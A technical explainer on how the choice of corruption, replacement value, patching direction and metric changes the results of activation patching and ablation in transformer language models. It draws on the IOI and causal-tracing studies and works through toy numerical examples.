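# How the choice of corruption, baseline and metric changes the results of activation patching and ablation

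## How patching and ablation measure a component's importance

Activation patching and ablation are techniques for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the numbers that one part has just computed, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes. The part probably matters if a correct answer disappears or a lost one returns, and it probably contributed little if the output hardly changes. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that a person can follow.

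The researcher has to replace the original numbers with something, and no replacement is obviously neutral. Researchers use zeros, averages, random noise or the numbers from a different sentence, and they score the output in several ways. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, observed that each paper tended to use its own method, and found that different methods could produce different results for the same model.

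### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an embedding, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer in a stack then adds its output to these vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream, which is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

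Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are the two kinds of component that add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them), takes a weighted average of their residual stream vectors, and adds a transformed version of that average at its own position. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It passes the vector through a large set of neurons, which are simple units with a nonlinear response, and adds the result back. A component's activation is the vector it outputs on a given input. GPT-2 small, the model used in many of the experiments below, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It has 117 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and findings about it may not carry over to large models.

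After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

Because each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, and the conversion to logits is linear apart from a rescaling step, each component makes its own direct contribution to each logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) shows how to calculate that contribution without intervening on the model. But a head in an early layer also affects the logits indirectly, by changing the input to every later component. To measure the head's total effect, a researcher has to change its activation and recompute everything after it.

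### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda explain activation patching with a pair of prompts about landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the answer is "Paris". The researcher stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its stored value from the clean run.

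If the third run moves the model towards "Paris", the component carried something that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. To put a number on this, choose a metric m, some figure computed from the model's output. Then:

patching effect = m(patched) − m(corrupted)

normalised effect = (m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

A normalised effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the metric, and 1 means that it restored the clean result. If the metric is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the patching effect is 2 and the normalised effect is 0.25. The normalised effect can be negative, when patching a component moves the output away from the right answer, and it can also exceed 1. Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every head or every layer and plot the effects as a map of the model.

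Patching cannot detect components that behave identically on both prompts, so its results depend on how the prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the Colosseum prompt. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the components that represent the prompt's language, and may not affect those that recall facts.

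Patching can work in either direction. Denoising, the procedure described above, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test which ones the model needs to keep the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric.

### What goes in the activation's place

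Ferrando and colleagues write all these interventions in one notation: f(x | do(c = h)) is the model's output on input x when the experimenter forces component c to output h. Ablation means running the model on the clean prompt and choosing an h that removes the component's contribution. The candidates are:

- Zero ablation: h is a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation: h is the average of c's activation over a reference set of prompts.
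- Resample ablation: h is c's activation on another prompt. If that prompt is the corrupted one, this is noising under a different name.
- Optimal ablation: h is the constant that keeps the model's expected loss, its average prediction error, as low as possible while c is out of action.

Each of these methods can be implemented in different ways. For instance, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position over 20,000 samples. Under zero and optimal ablation, it does not ablate the first position, because the activation there is the same for every input.

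The effect of mean ablation also depends on the reference set. As Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpretability in the Wild*, it removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If every reference sentence calls for a name at a certain point, a head's average activation can still encode that a name belongs there, but not which name. Zero ablation removes both. Wang and colleagues add that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average activation as a built-in offset. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

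The two most common ways to corrupt a prompt are token swap and Gaussian noising. Token swap, also called symmetric token replacement, replaces the key tokens with similar ones of the same length, as in the landmark example. Gaussian noising keeps the prompt but adds random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, typically with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Noising is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but it provides no natural wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda therefore used "Rome" from the token swap to compare the two methods on metrics that require a wrong answer.

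### Reading the output

Write r for the correct answer and r′ for a chosen wrong one.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Probability | P(r) |
| Log probability | log P(r) |
| Logit difference | logit(r) − logit(r′) |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P(t)), summed over all tokens t |
| Accuracy | share of prompts on which r has the highest logit |

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares a run's whole output distribution with the clean run's. It falls as the patched run's output gets closer to the clean run's, so the patching effect is the corrupted run's divergence minus the patched run's. The logit difference equals log P(r) − log P(r′), because the softmax denominator cancels. A logit difference of d therefore means that r is exp(d) times as probable as r′, whatever probability the model gives to the rest of the vocabulary.

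### A test case with names: indirect object identification

Two experiments from 2022 are often used as test cases. In the first, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, or IOI, and generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and random names. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which on a single prompt would mean odds of about 35 to 1. The mean probability of the correct name was 49%, and much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

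They found a circuit, a subset of components and connections that together produce the behaviour. Its 26 attention heads together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" attend back to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction Heads write much the same signal, but they rely on Previous Token Heads, which copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, where the Induction Heads can read it. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) then move the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the three Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name instead and copy it to the output, which raises the logit of "Mary".

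Two further heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads, do the reverse. They lower the logit of the name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident and so limit the loss when it is wrong. Another eight heads, the Backup Name Mover Heads, mostly do something else until an experimenter ablates the regular Name Movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

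The team found these heads by working backwards from the logits with a refinement they named path patching. Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives from the patched one, whereas path patching changes it only along chosen connections. The corrupted prompts, from a set called ABC, used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

For the final check, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit at each token position, using averages over ABC prompts, and left the MLP layers running. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which gave it a faithfulness of 87%. In a stricter test, they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09. Later studies often judge methods against the circuit's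 26 heads, but the list is incomplete by this test and was derived using only one corrupted prompt set, one replacement value and one metric.

### A test case with facts: causal tracing

The second test case is about where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). Their method, causal tracing, is denoising with Gaussian noise as the corruption. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle", which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%. Then they restored clean activations at one token and layer at a time and recorded how much of the probability came back.

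The total effect is P(clean) − P(corrupted), and the indirect effect is the part that patching recovers, P(restored) − P(corrupted). The indirect effect is thus the patching effect measured in probability, and dividing it by the total effect gives the normalised version.

Restoration helped in the last few layers at the final token, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. It also helped in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, long before the model has to answer, which was a new finding. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 at that token brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, a little under half of the total effect of 18.6. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time because single layers had negligible effects. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect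 peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

In a further control, the team froze that token's MLP layers at their corrupted values. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring it in higher layers still had most of its effect. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern.

From this they concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They supported this claim by editing the weights of a single middle MLP layer, which changed individual facts in the model's output. The traces looked similar in models of up to 20 billion parameters, although early attention layers mattered more in two of them. Noise from other distributions produced the same pattern with smaller effects, and noise at one standard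 deviation disturbed the predictions too little for a useful measurement. All of these checks used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric.

### From gender bias to circuits

Both experiments build on earlier work. Ferrando and colleagues point to studies from 2019 in which researchers removed a sizeable share of a transformer's attention heads, sometimes with little loss of performance. Patching grew out of *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which borrowed a method from causal statistics. The textbook example of the method is a drug that gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin in this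 example.

They studied gender bias. In one example, a model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". This is a patching experiment that uses a token swap as the corruption and a ratio of probabilities as the metric. On one bias dataset, intervening on just ten heads of GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

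A parallel line of work used the same operation to test hypotheses about what an activation represents. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the activation that supposedly holds the sum of the first two with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They call this an interchange intervention, a term that dates from 2020.

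Activation patching spread quickly after the two papers of 2022. In 2023, an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automated the search for circuits by removing connections from the model one after another. The same year, Zhang and Nanda published what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic study of the variants of activation patching. The terminology was never standardized, and "causal tracing", "interchange intervention", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" can all refer to activation patching. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) applies the method to transformers that perform symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data. It uses mean, resample and token-swap patching to avoid the unnatural activations that zeros and noise can cause.

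### The choices an experimenter makes

Anyone who sets up such an experiment has a good deal to decide. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions for the intervention alone:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to overwrite a component's whole output, a single connection between two components, or an entire path from input to output
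- which replacement value to use
- at which token positions to intervene
- whether to destroy the clean signal or to restore it
- when testing a circuit, whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies, including the two test cases above, and no two had made the same six choices. Besides these six, researchers must also choose a metric and a corrupted prompt, including which of its tokens to change. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, which becomes impractical in large models, so some researchers use a gradient to estimate all the effects at once, a method called attribution patching.

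## Why the replacement value, the direction and the metric change the answer

These choices would matter even in a model whose output was just the sum of its components' outputs, with no component affecting any other. Zero, mean and resample ablation could still give different answers about which component matters most.

A sum describes a transformer's last step fairly well, since only the rescaling before the logits is nonlinear. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) made the sum exact in a language model with 7 billion parameters by holding the scaling factor at its value from the original run. The sum leaves out a component's effects on later components, which are discussed below.

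### Three components and three rankings

In this example, the output number, called the readout, is the sum of three components, p, q and r. On the clean prompt their values are 3, 2 and 2.5, so the readout is 7.5. The upper half of the table gives their values in three situations, and the lower half gives the drop in the readout when a researcher ablates only one component.

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
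| Value on the clean prompt | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean over the reference set | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Value on the counterfactual prompt | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Drop under zero ablation | **3** | 2 | 2.5 |
| Drop under mean ablation | 0 | 2 | **2.5** |
| Drop under resample ablation | 0 | **4** | 0.5 |

Zero ablation ranks p first, mean ablation ranks r first, and resampling ranks q first. All three rankings are correct. Component p writes the same 3 on every prompt, so it supplies a good part of the readout but contributes nothing to the difference between prompts. Component q reverses its sign between the two prompts and accounts for most of the difference between them. Component r varies a lot across the reference set, but these two prompts are similar in whatever r responds to.

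In general, let c(x) be what a component contributes on prompt x, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of that contribution over the reference set. If the counterfactual prompt x′ is an independent draw from the same set, then:

| Method | Drop on prompt x | Mean squared drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | c(x) | μ² + σ² |
| Mean ablation | c(x) − μ | σ² |
| Resample ablation | c(x) − c(x′) | 2σ² |

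The last row has a factor of 2 because c(x) − c(x′) is the difference between two independent deviations from the mean, each with variance σ². Resampling therefore produces effects about 1.4 (√2) times as large as mean ablation for the same component. Zero ablation produces larger effects than resampling when μ² exceeds σ², that is, for components with a large constant output. The drops are squared because, under mean ablation and resampling, the signed drops average to zero over the reference set.

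If the researcher instead keeps the clean prompt fixed and averages the drop over many counterfactual prompts, c(x′) averages to μ and the result is the same as under mean ablation. In the example, q's drop would average 2 and r's 2.5, so the earlier 4 and 0.5 reflect the choice of a single counterfactual prompt. McGrath and colleagues point out that the two methods are different operations, since mean ablation inserts the average activation while resampling averages the effects of many insertions. The two methods agree only when the readout is linear. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each clean prompt, and the effect still varied substantially from one replacement to the next.

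### What each replacement value removes

Zero ablation removes everything a component writes, including any constant. Because zero is an arbitrary value, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation as a check. Zero has a clearer meaning in a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* argues that later layers of such a model learn to treat a zero as a sign that the component carries no information. But dropout also tends to make a model spread the same computation over many components, which makes that computation harder to locate.

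Mean ablation removes only what varies over the reference set. Miller and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it separates a precise task from processing that every prompt requires, such as generic grammar. But suppose a researcher doubles the reference set in the example by adding unrelated prompts on which p writes nothing. The mean of p falls from 3 to 1.5, and the drop from ablating p on the clean prompt rises from 0 to 1.5, although neither the model nor the clean prompt has changed.

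Resampling removes the same variation and then inserts the other prompt's information. It helps to split the drop in two:

c(x) − c(x′) = (c(x) − μ) + (μ − c(x′))

The first bracket is the effect of losing information about the clean prompt, and the second is the effect of adding information about the other prompt. For q, the first effect is 2 and the second adds another 2. For r, the first effect is 2.5, but the second offsets 2 of it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls these effects deletion and spoofing. It illustrates them with a classifier that has two inputs, two labels and a single component that tells the inputs apart. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, and its loss, measured as KL divergence from the original output, would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's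 activation from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

Whether insertion is a fault depends on the research question. One objection to resampling, raised in the forum exchange *Would you ever really want mean ablation*, is that it biases the model towards a particular corrupt output. This is a problem when measuring how much the model relies on q's information, but q's 4 is the right number when looking for the components that make the model answer differently on these two prompts. Zero ablation is defended in the same exchange as a way to study how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, which for this readout would require p's 3 as well.

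The mean also has a mathematical justification. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that if the rest of the computation is linear in the component's activation, the mean is the constant that minimizes the expected squared change in the output. Optimal ablation extends this idea to nonlinear models by searching directly for the best constant.

### Which difference the other prompt introduces

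Patching only detects components that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual prompt matters as much as the choice of method. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt a single IOI sentence, each of which exposes different components. The clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the answer is "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
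|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | The answer is a new name in the same place | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now "John", the first name rather than the second | The identity and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now "John", but still the second name | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
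| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that depend on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names change and none occurs twice | The widest range of components in the circuit |

A head that records only whether the repeated name came first or second would have an effect in the second row but not in the third. So two researchers who both say they "patched IOI with a token swap" could disagree about this head without either being mistaken. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when exploring, because a positive result then has fewer possible explanations. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

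### An average that no prompt produces

So far the readout has been a sum, but real networks pass activations through nonlinear steps, where the mean can be a poor substitute for a typical value. For example, if a component writes +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never writes.

If later layers simply add this number to the readout, the earlier formulas hold. Mean ablation changes the readout by 1 every time, while resampling changes it by 0 or by 2 with equal probability, so the mean squares are 1 and 2. But suppose that two later neurons convert the number a into its absolute value:

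|a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a)

Suppose a component's value is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and later neurons compute its absolute value using ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is 1 on every prompt. Resampling never changes it, because +1 and −1 have the same absolute value. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the result falls from 1 to 0. Mean ablation therefore shows a large effect for a component whose variation doesn't affect the result, and this effect comes entirely from inserting a value that the later neurons never receive in ordinary use.

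The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour by resampling activations, makes this objection more generally. A module's activations may occupy a curved or disconnected region of space, and their mean may lie outside it. Training has not constrained what the model does at such a point, so the ablated model can score worse or better than it should. The appendix gives the example of a regression model (one that predicts a number) whose predictions are larger when an irrelevant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation makes the module look useful on data where the model usually predicts too high, because it increases the error, and harmful on data where the model usually predicts too low, because it reduces the error.

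A related problem is that a single neuron's mean activation can be a value it never produces. If a neuron outputs 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) observes that a neuron's activations often have a prominent peak, and proposes the most common value as the replacement, which would be 0 in this example. Resampling avoids this problem for each component alone, since every replacement is a value the component has produced. It can still create an unnatural combination, because the rest of the network is processing a different prompt.

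### Noising and denoising with AND and OR gates

When the readout is a sum, the direction of patching makes no difference. The readout on the counterfactual prompt is 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, and copying q's clean value into that run raises it to 7. This gain of 4 equals the drop that q's counterfactual value caused in the clean run. The two effects stop being equal once components interact.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the failure with logic gates. Two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which determines the output. A clean activation counts as 1 and a corrupted one as 0. As an AND gate, C outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and as an OR gate it outputs 1 if at least one is.

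| How C combines A and B | Clean run (1, 1) | Noising A (0, 1) | Corrupted run (0, 0) | Denoising A (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising A breaks the AND gate because C needs both inputs, but the OR gate still works because B is intact. Denoising A alone restores the OR gate but not the AND gate, because B is still corrupted. Swapping A and B gives the same results. A researcher who only uses noising would conclude that neither input to an OR gate matters, and one who only uses denoising would conclude the same about an AND gate.

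Ordinary neurons can implement both gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(A + B − 1) is an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) is an OR gate. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC algorithm, used the OR formula in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads as the inputs. Both heads belonged in the circuit, but neither ACDC nor the two methods the paper compared it with identified both.

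*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why an algorithm that tests connections one after another, and leaves the rejected ones corrupted, finds only half of an OR gate under noising. Suppose the gate has inputs A and B, and the algorithm tests A first. Corrupting A has no effect, so the algorithm rejects it. When it then corrupts B, both inputs are corrupted and the output collapses, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. The same thing happens with AND gates under denoising.

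They used the differences between noising and denoising results to sort the connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They classed a connection as AND if only noising found it, as OR if only denoising found it, and as ADDER (their name for a sum) if both did. Then they removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the output by KL divergence, with 30 repetitions per component. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR connection changed it little. Removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one. The OR result is partly circular, since a connection only counted as OR if noising had failed to find it. The comparisons between one and two removals are better evidence, because the sorting did not use pairs.

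If the noising search returns many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections are misclassified as AND because the shorter denoising list leaves them out. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two lists about equally long. In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as alternative copies of one step, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same combination of noising and denoising to recover all three kinds of gate.

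Noising and denoising also differ in which steps of a circuit they reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the model needs both word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring either word alone is not enough, but restoring the neuron recovers the answer because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of activations that together carry the signal at some depth, and may miss every earlier step.

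Real models rarely contain perfect gates. The backup heads in IOI resemble OR gates, but McGrath and colleagues found that this kind of compensation is incomplete. When they ablated an attention layer in their model, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2 to the answer's logit would reduce the logit by only 0.6.

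The replacement value can even determine whether a backup module takes over. *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model, trained with dropout, that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but switches to M3 when dropout sets M2 to zero. Zero ablation of M2 triggers the switch, so performance hardly changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Mean ablation does the same if M2's mean is zero. Resampling gives M2 a plausible but wrong value, which does not trigger the switch, so performance falls. Mean ablation gave the larger effect in the absolute-value example, so neither mean ablation nor resampling reliably gives the larger effect.

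Because of such interactions, a small effect in one direction is weak evidence about the effect in the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that neither result limits the other without further assumptions.

### The arithmetic of metrics

Metrics disagree for a simpler reason: they rescale the same change in the logits differently. Suppose that the model can give only two answers, and let d be the logit difference between the right one and the wrong one. The probability of the right answer is then the sigmoid function of d:

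P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at d = 0. IOI with the two names swapped in the corrupted prompt gives a realistic starting point. The logit difference averages about 3.5 on ordinary IOI prompts. Swapping the names makes the model prefer the other name by about the same margin, so a researcher who still scores "Mary" minus "John" starts from about −3.5.

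The table shows how each metric changes when a patch moves the logit difference by 1. KL divergence is relative to a clean run with d = 3.5, and a positive number means the patched output has moved closer to the clean output.

| Logit difference | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Fall in KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 → −4.5 | −0.018 | −0.98 | −0.95 | wrong → wrong |
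| −3.5 → −2.5 | +0.047 | +0.95 | +0.92 | wrong → wrong |
| −0.5 → 0.5 | +0.245 | +0.50 | +0.47 | wrong → right |
| 0 → 1 | +0.231 | +0.38 | +0.35 | tie → right |
| 3.5 → 4.5 | +0.018 | +0.02 | −0.01 | right → right |

When the metric is probability, components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads, can be hard to spot. At a logit difference of −3.5, the right answer has a probability of 0.029, so restoring a harmful component can lower it by at most 0.029, while restoring a helpful one can raise it by up to 0.971. In the causal tracing experiments of Meng and colleagues, the average probability after corruption was about 8.5%, so the average harmful effect of a restoration could not have exceeded about 8.5 percentage points. The size of a helpful effect also depends on the starting point. Adding 1 to the logit difference raises the probability by 0.047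 from −3.5 and by 0.231 from 0, about five times as much.

In the three-component example, if the readout is a logit difference, noising q lowers it from 7.5 to 3.5 and denoising q raises it from 3 to 7, a change of 4 in both cases. In probability, the drop is 0.029 and the gain is 0.047, so the direction of patching matters even though the components' contributions to the logit difference simply add.

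When the correct answer's probability is low, its log probability changes almost one for one with the logit difference, so it shows harmful components as clearly as helpful ones. As the probability approaches 1, the log probability stops changing. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for an experiment in which GPT-2 medium names the Eiffel Tower's city. Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit difference appears as a jump in probability, and after that layer the log probability levels off.

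Log probability also depends on the other tokens the model might output, not only on the choice between the two names. Suppose that "Mary", "John" and "the" have logits of 3.5, 0 and 3, and ignore all other tokens. "Mary" has a probability of 61%. A patch that lowers the logit of "the" from 3 to 0 raises this probability to 94% and the log probability by 0.43, without changing the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

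**KL divergence** covers the whole output, so it responds to that patch even if the researcher doesn't care about the word "the". It also measures how far the output moved but not in which direction. Starting from a clean two-answer run with d = 3.5, one ablation might raise the logit difference to 4.5 and another might lower it to 2.5. The KL divergence is 0.011 in the first case and 0.020 in the second. Both are positive, although the first ablation made the model more confident in the right answer and the second made it less confident. The ambiguity is smaller in the corrupted run, because the clean output is far away in a known direction.

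**Accuracy** changes only when the top answer changes. In the three-component example, the lowest readout after any of the nine ablations is 3.5, which is still positive, so accuracy would stay at 100%. All three components would look unimportant, although together they produce the whole readout. Conversely, if many components each add a little, the one that moves the answer over the threshold can appear responsible for the whole effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the fractional fall in logit difference as its main metric, rather than the share of predictions that flip, for much the same reason. A patch that lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 removes 86% of it without changing the prediction.

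The **logit difference** is linear in the logits, so a component that adds 1 to the difference scores 1, whatever the other components do. The metric ignores any change that the two answers share. In the example with "Mary", "John" and "the", suppose we ablate a component that adds 3 to the logit of every name. "Mary" falls to 0.5 and "John" to −3, so the logit difference is still 3.5. But the probability of "Mary" drops from 61% to 8%, the model now completes the sentence with "the", and the KL divergence from the clean run is 0.98. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this insensitivity an advantage when the aim is to study how the model picks one name over another, and not how it decides that a name should come next. A researcher who wants to explain the whole prediction would miss an essential component.

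The logit difference can also rise when a patch damages the computation. On the swapped IOI prompt, it is −3.5 in the corrupted run and 3.5 in the clean run. If a patch did so much damage that all tokens became equally likely, the logit difference would be 0 and the normalised effect would be (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5, as if the patch had recovered half of the behaviour. Checking the two names separately would reveal the damage, since the probability of "John" would have collapsed and "Mary" would be no more likely than any other token.

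## What measuring one component at a time can prove

Noising and denoising can assign different effects to the same component, because its effect may depend on what the other components are doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that the gap between the two effects is what causal statisticians call an interaction. Every noising result includes this interaction.

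### The interaction term

A patching experiment varies both the component's activation and the state of the rest of the model. Write Y(component, rest) for the metric, with each entry either clean or corrupted. Four runs cover all the combinations and give three quantities:

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)

denoising effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

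A researcher who only runs noising therefore measures the sum of the denoising effect and the interaction, and can't separate the two. The interaction is positive when the component matters more with the rest of the model clean, as with an input to an AND gate, and negative when it matters less, as with an input to an OR gate.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use terms from mediation analysis, calling the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. Denoising measures the component against a corrupted background, just as noising measures it against a clean one, and there is no algebraic reason to prefer either background. "Pure" therefore does not mean that denoising isolates what the component does by itself. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the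 pure indirect effect.

Components in a transformer are prone to interact because the residual stream carries information around each of them. When a researcher patches one head, the rest of the stream keeps its old content, and later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the old content and the patched activation. Suppose the stream is a single number z, which is 1 in the corrupted run, and the later layers output z². Restoring the head's clean activation adds 2 to z, and restoring the clean activations of everything else adds 3.

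| | Component clean | Component corrupted | Effect of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest clean | 6² = 36 | 4² = 16 | 20 (noising) |
| Rest corrupted | 3² = 9 | 1² = 1 | 8 (denoising) |

The interaction is 12. If the component added 1 instead of 2, the interaction would halve to 6. If the later layers output 5z instead of z², both effects would be 10 and the interaction would be zero.

The general formula has the same structure. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Then:

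interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how strongly the later computation curves. The interaction can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region, so a large interaction requires distant activations and a curved function between them. If the later computation is affine (linear plus a constant) in that region, the interaction is zero however far apart the activations are.

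### How much the interaction changes in trained models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of noising and denoising exactly for every attention head on five tasks, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They then compared the two rankings of heads using rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical.

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation, GPT-2 small |
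|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (a war that began in 1732 must end in a later year) | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement was highest where the two prompts were most alike, as the formula suggests. It fell further in some larger models, to 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. The team also moved the activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance they had moved.

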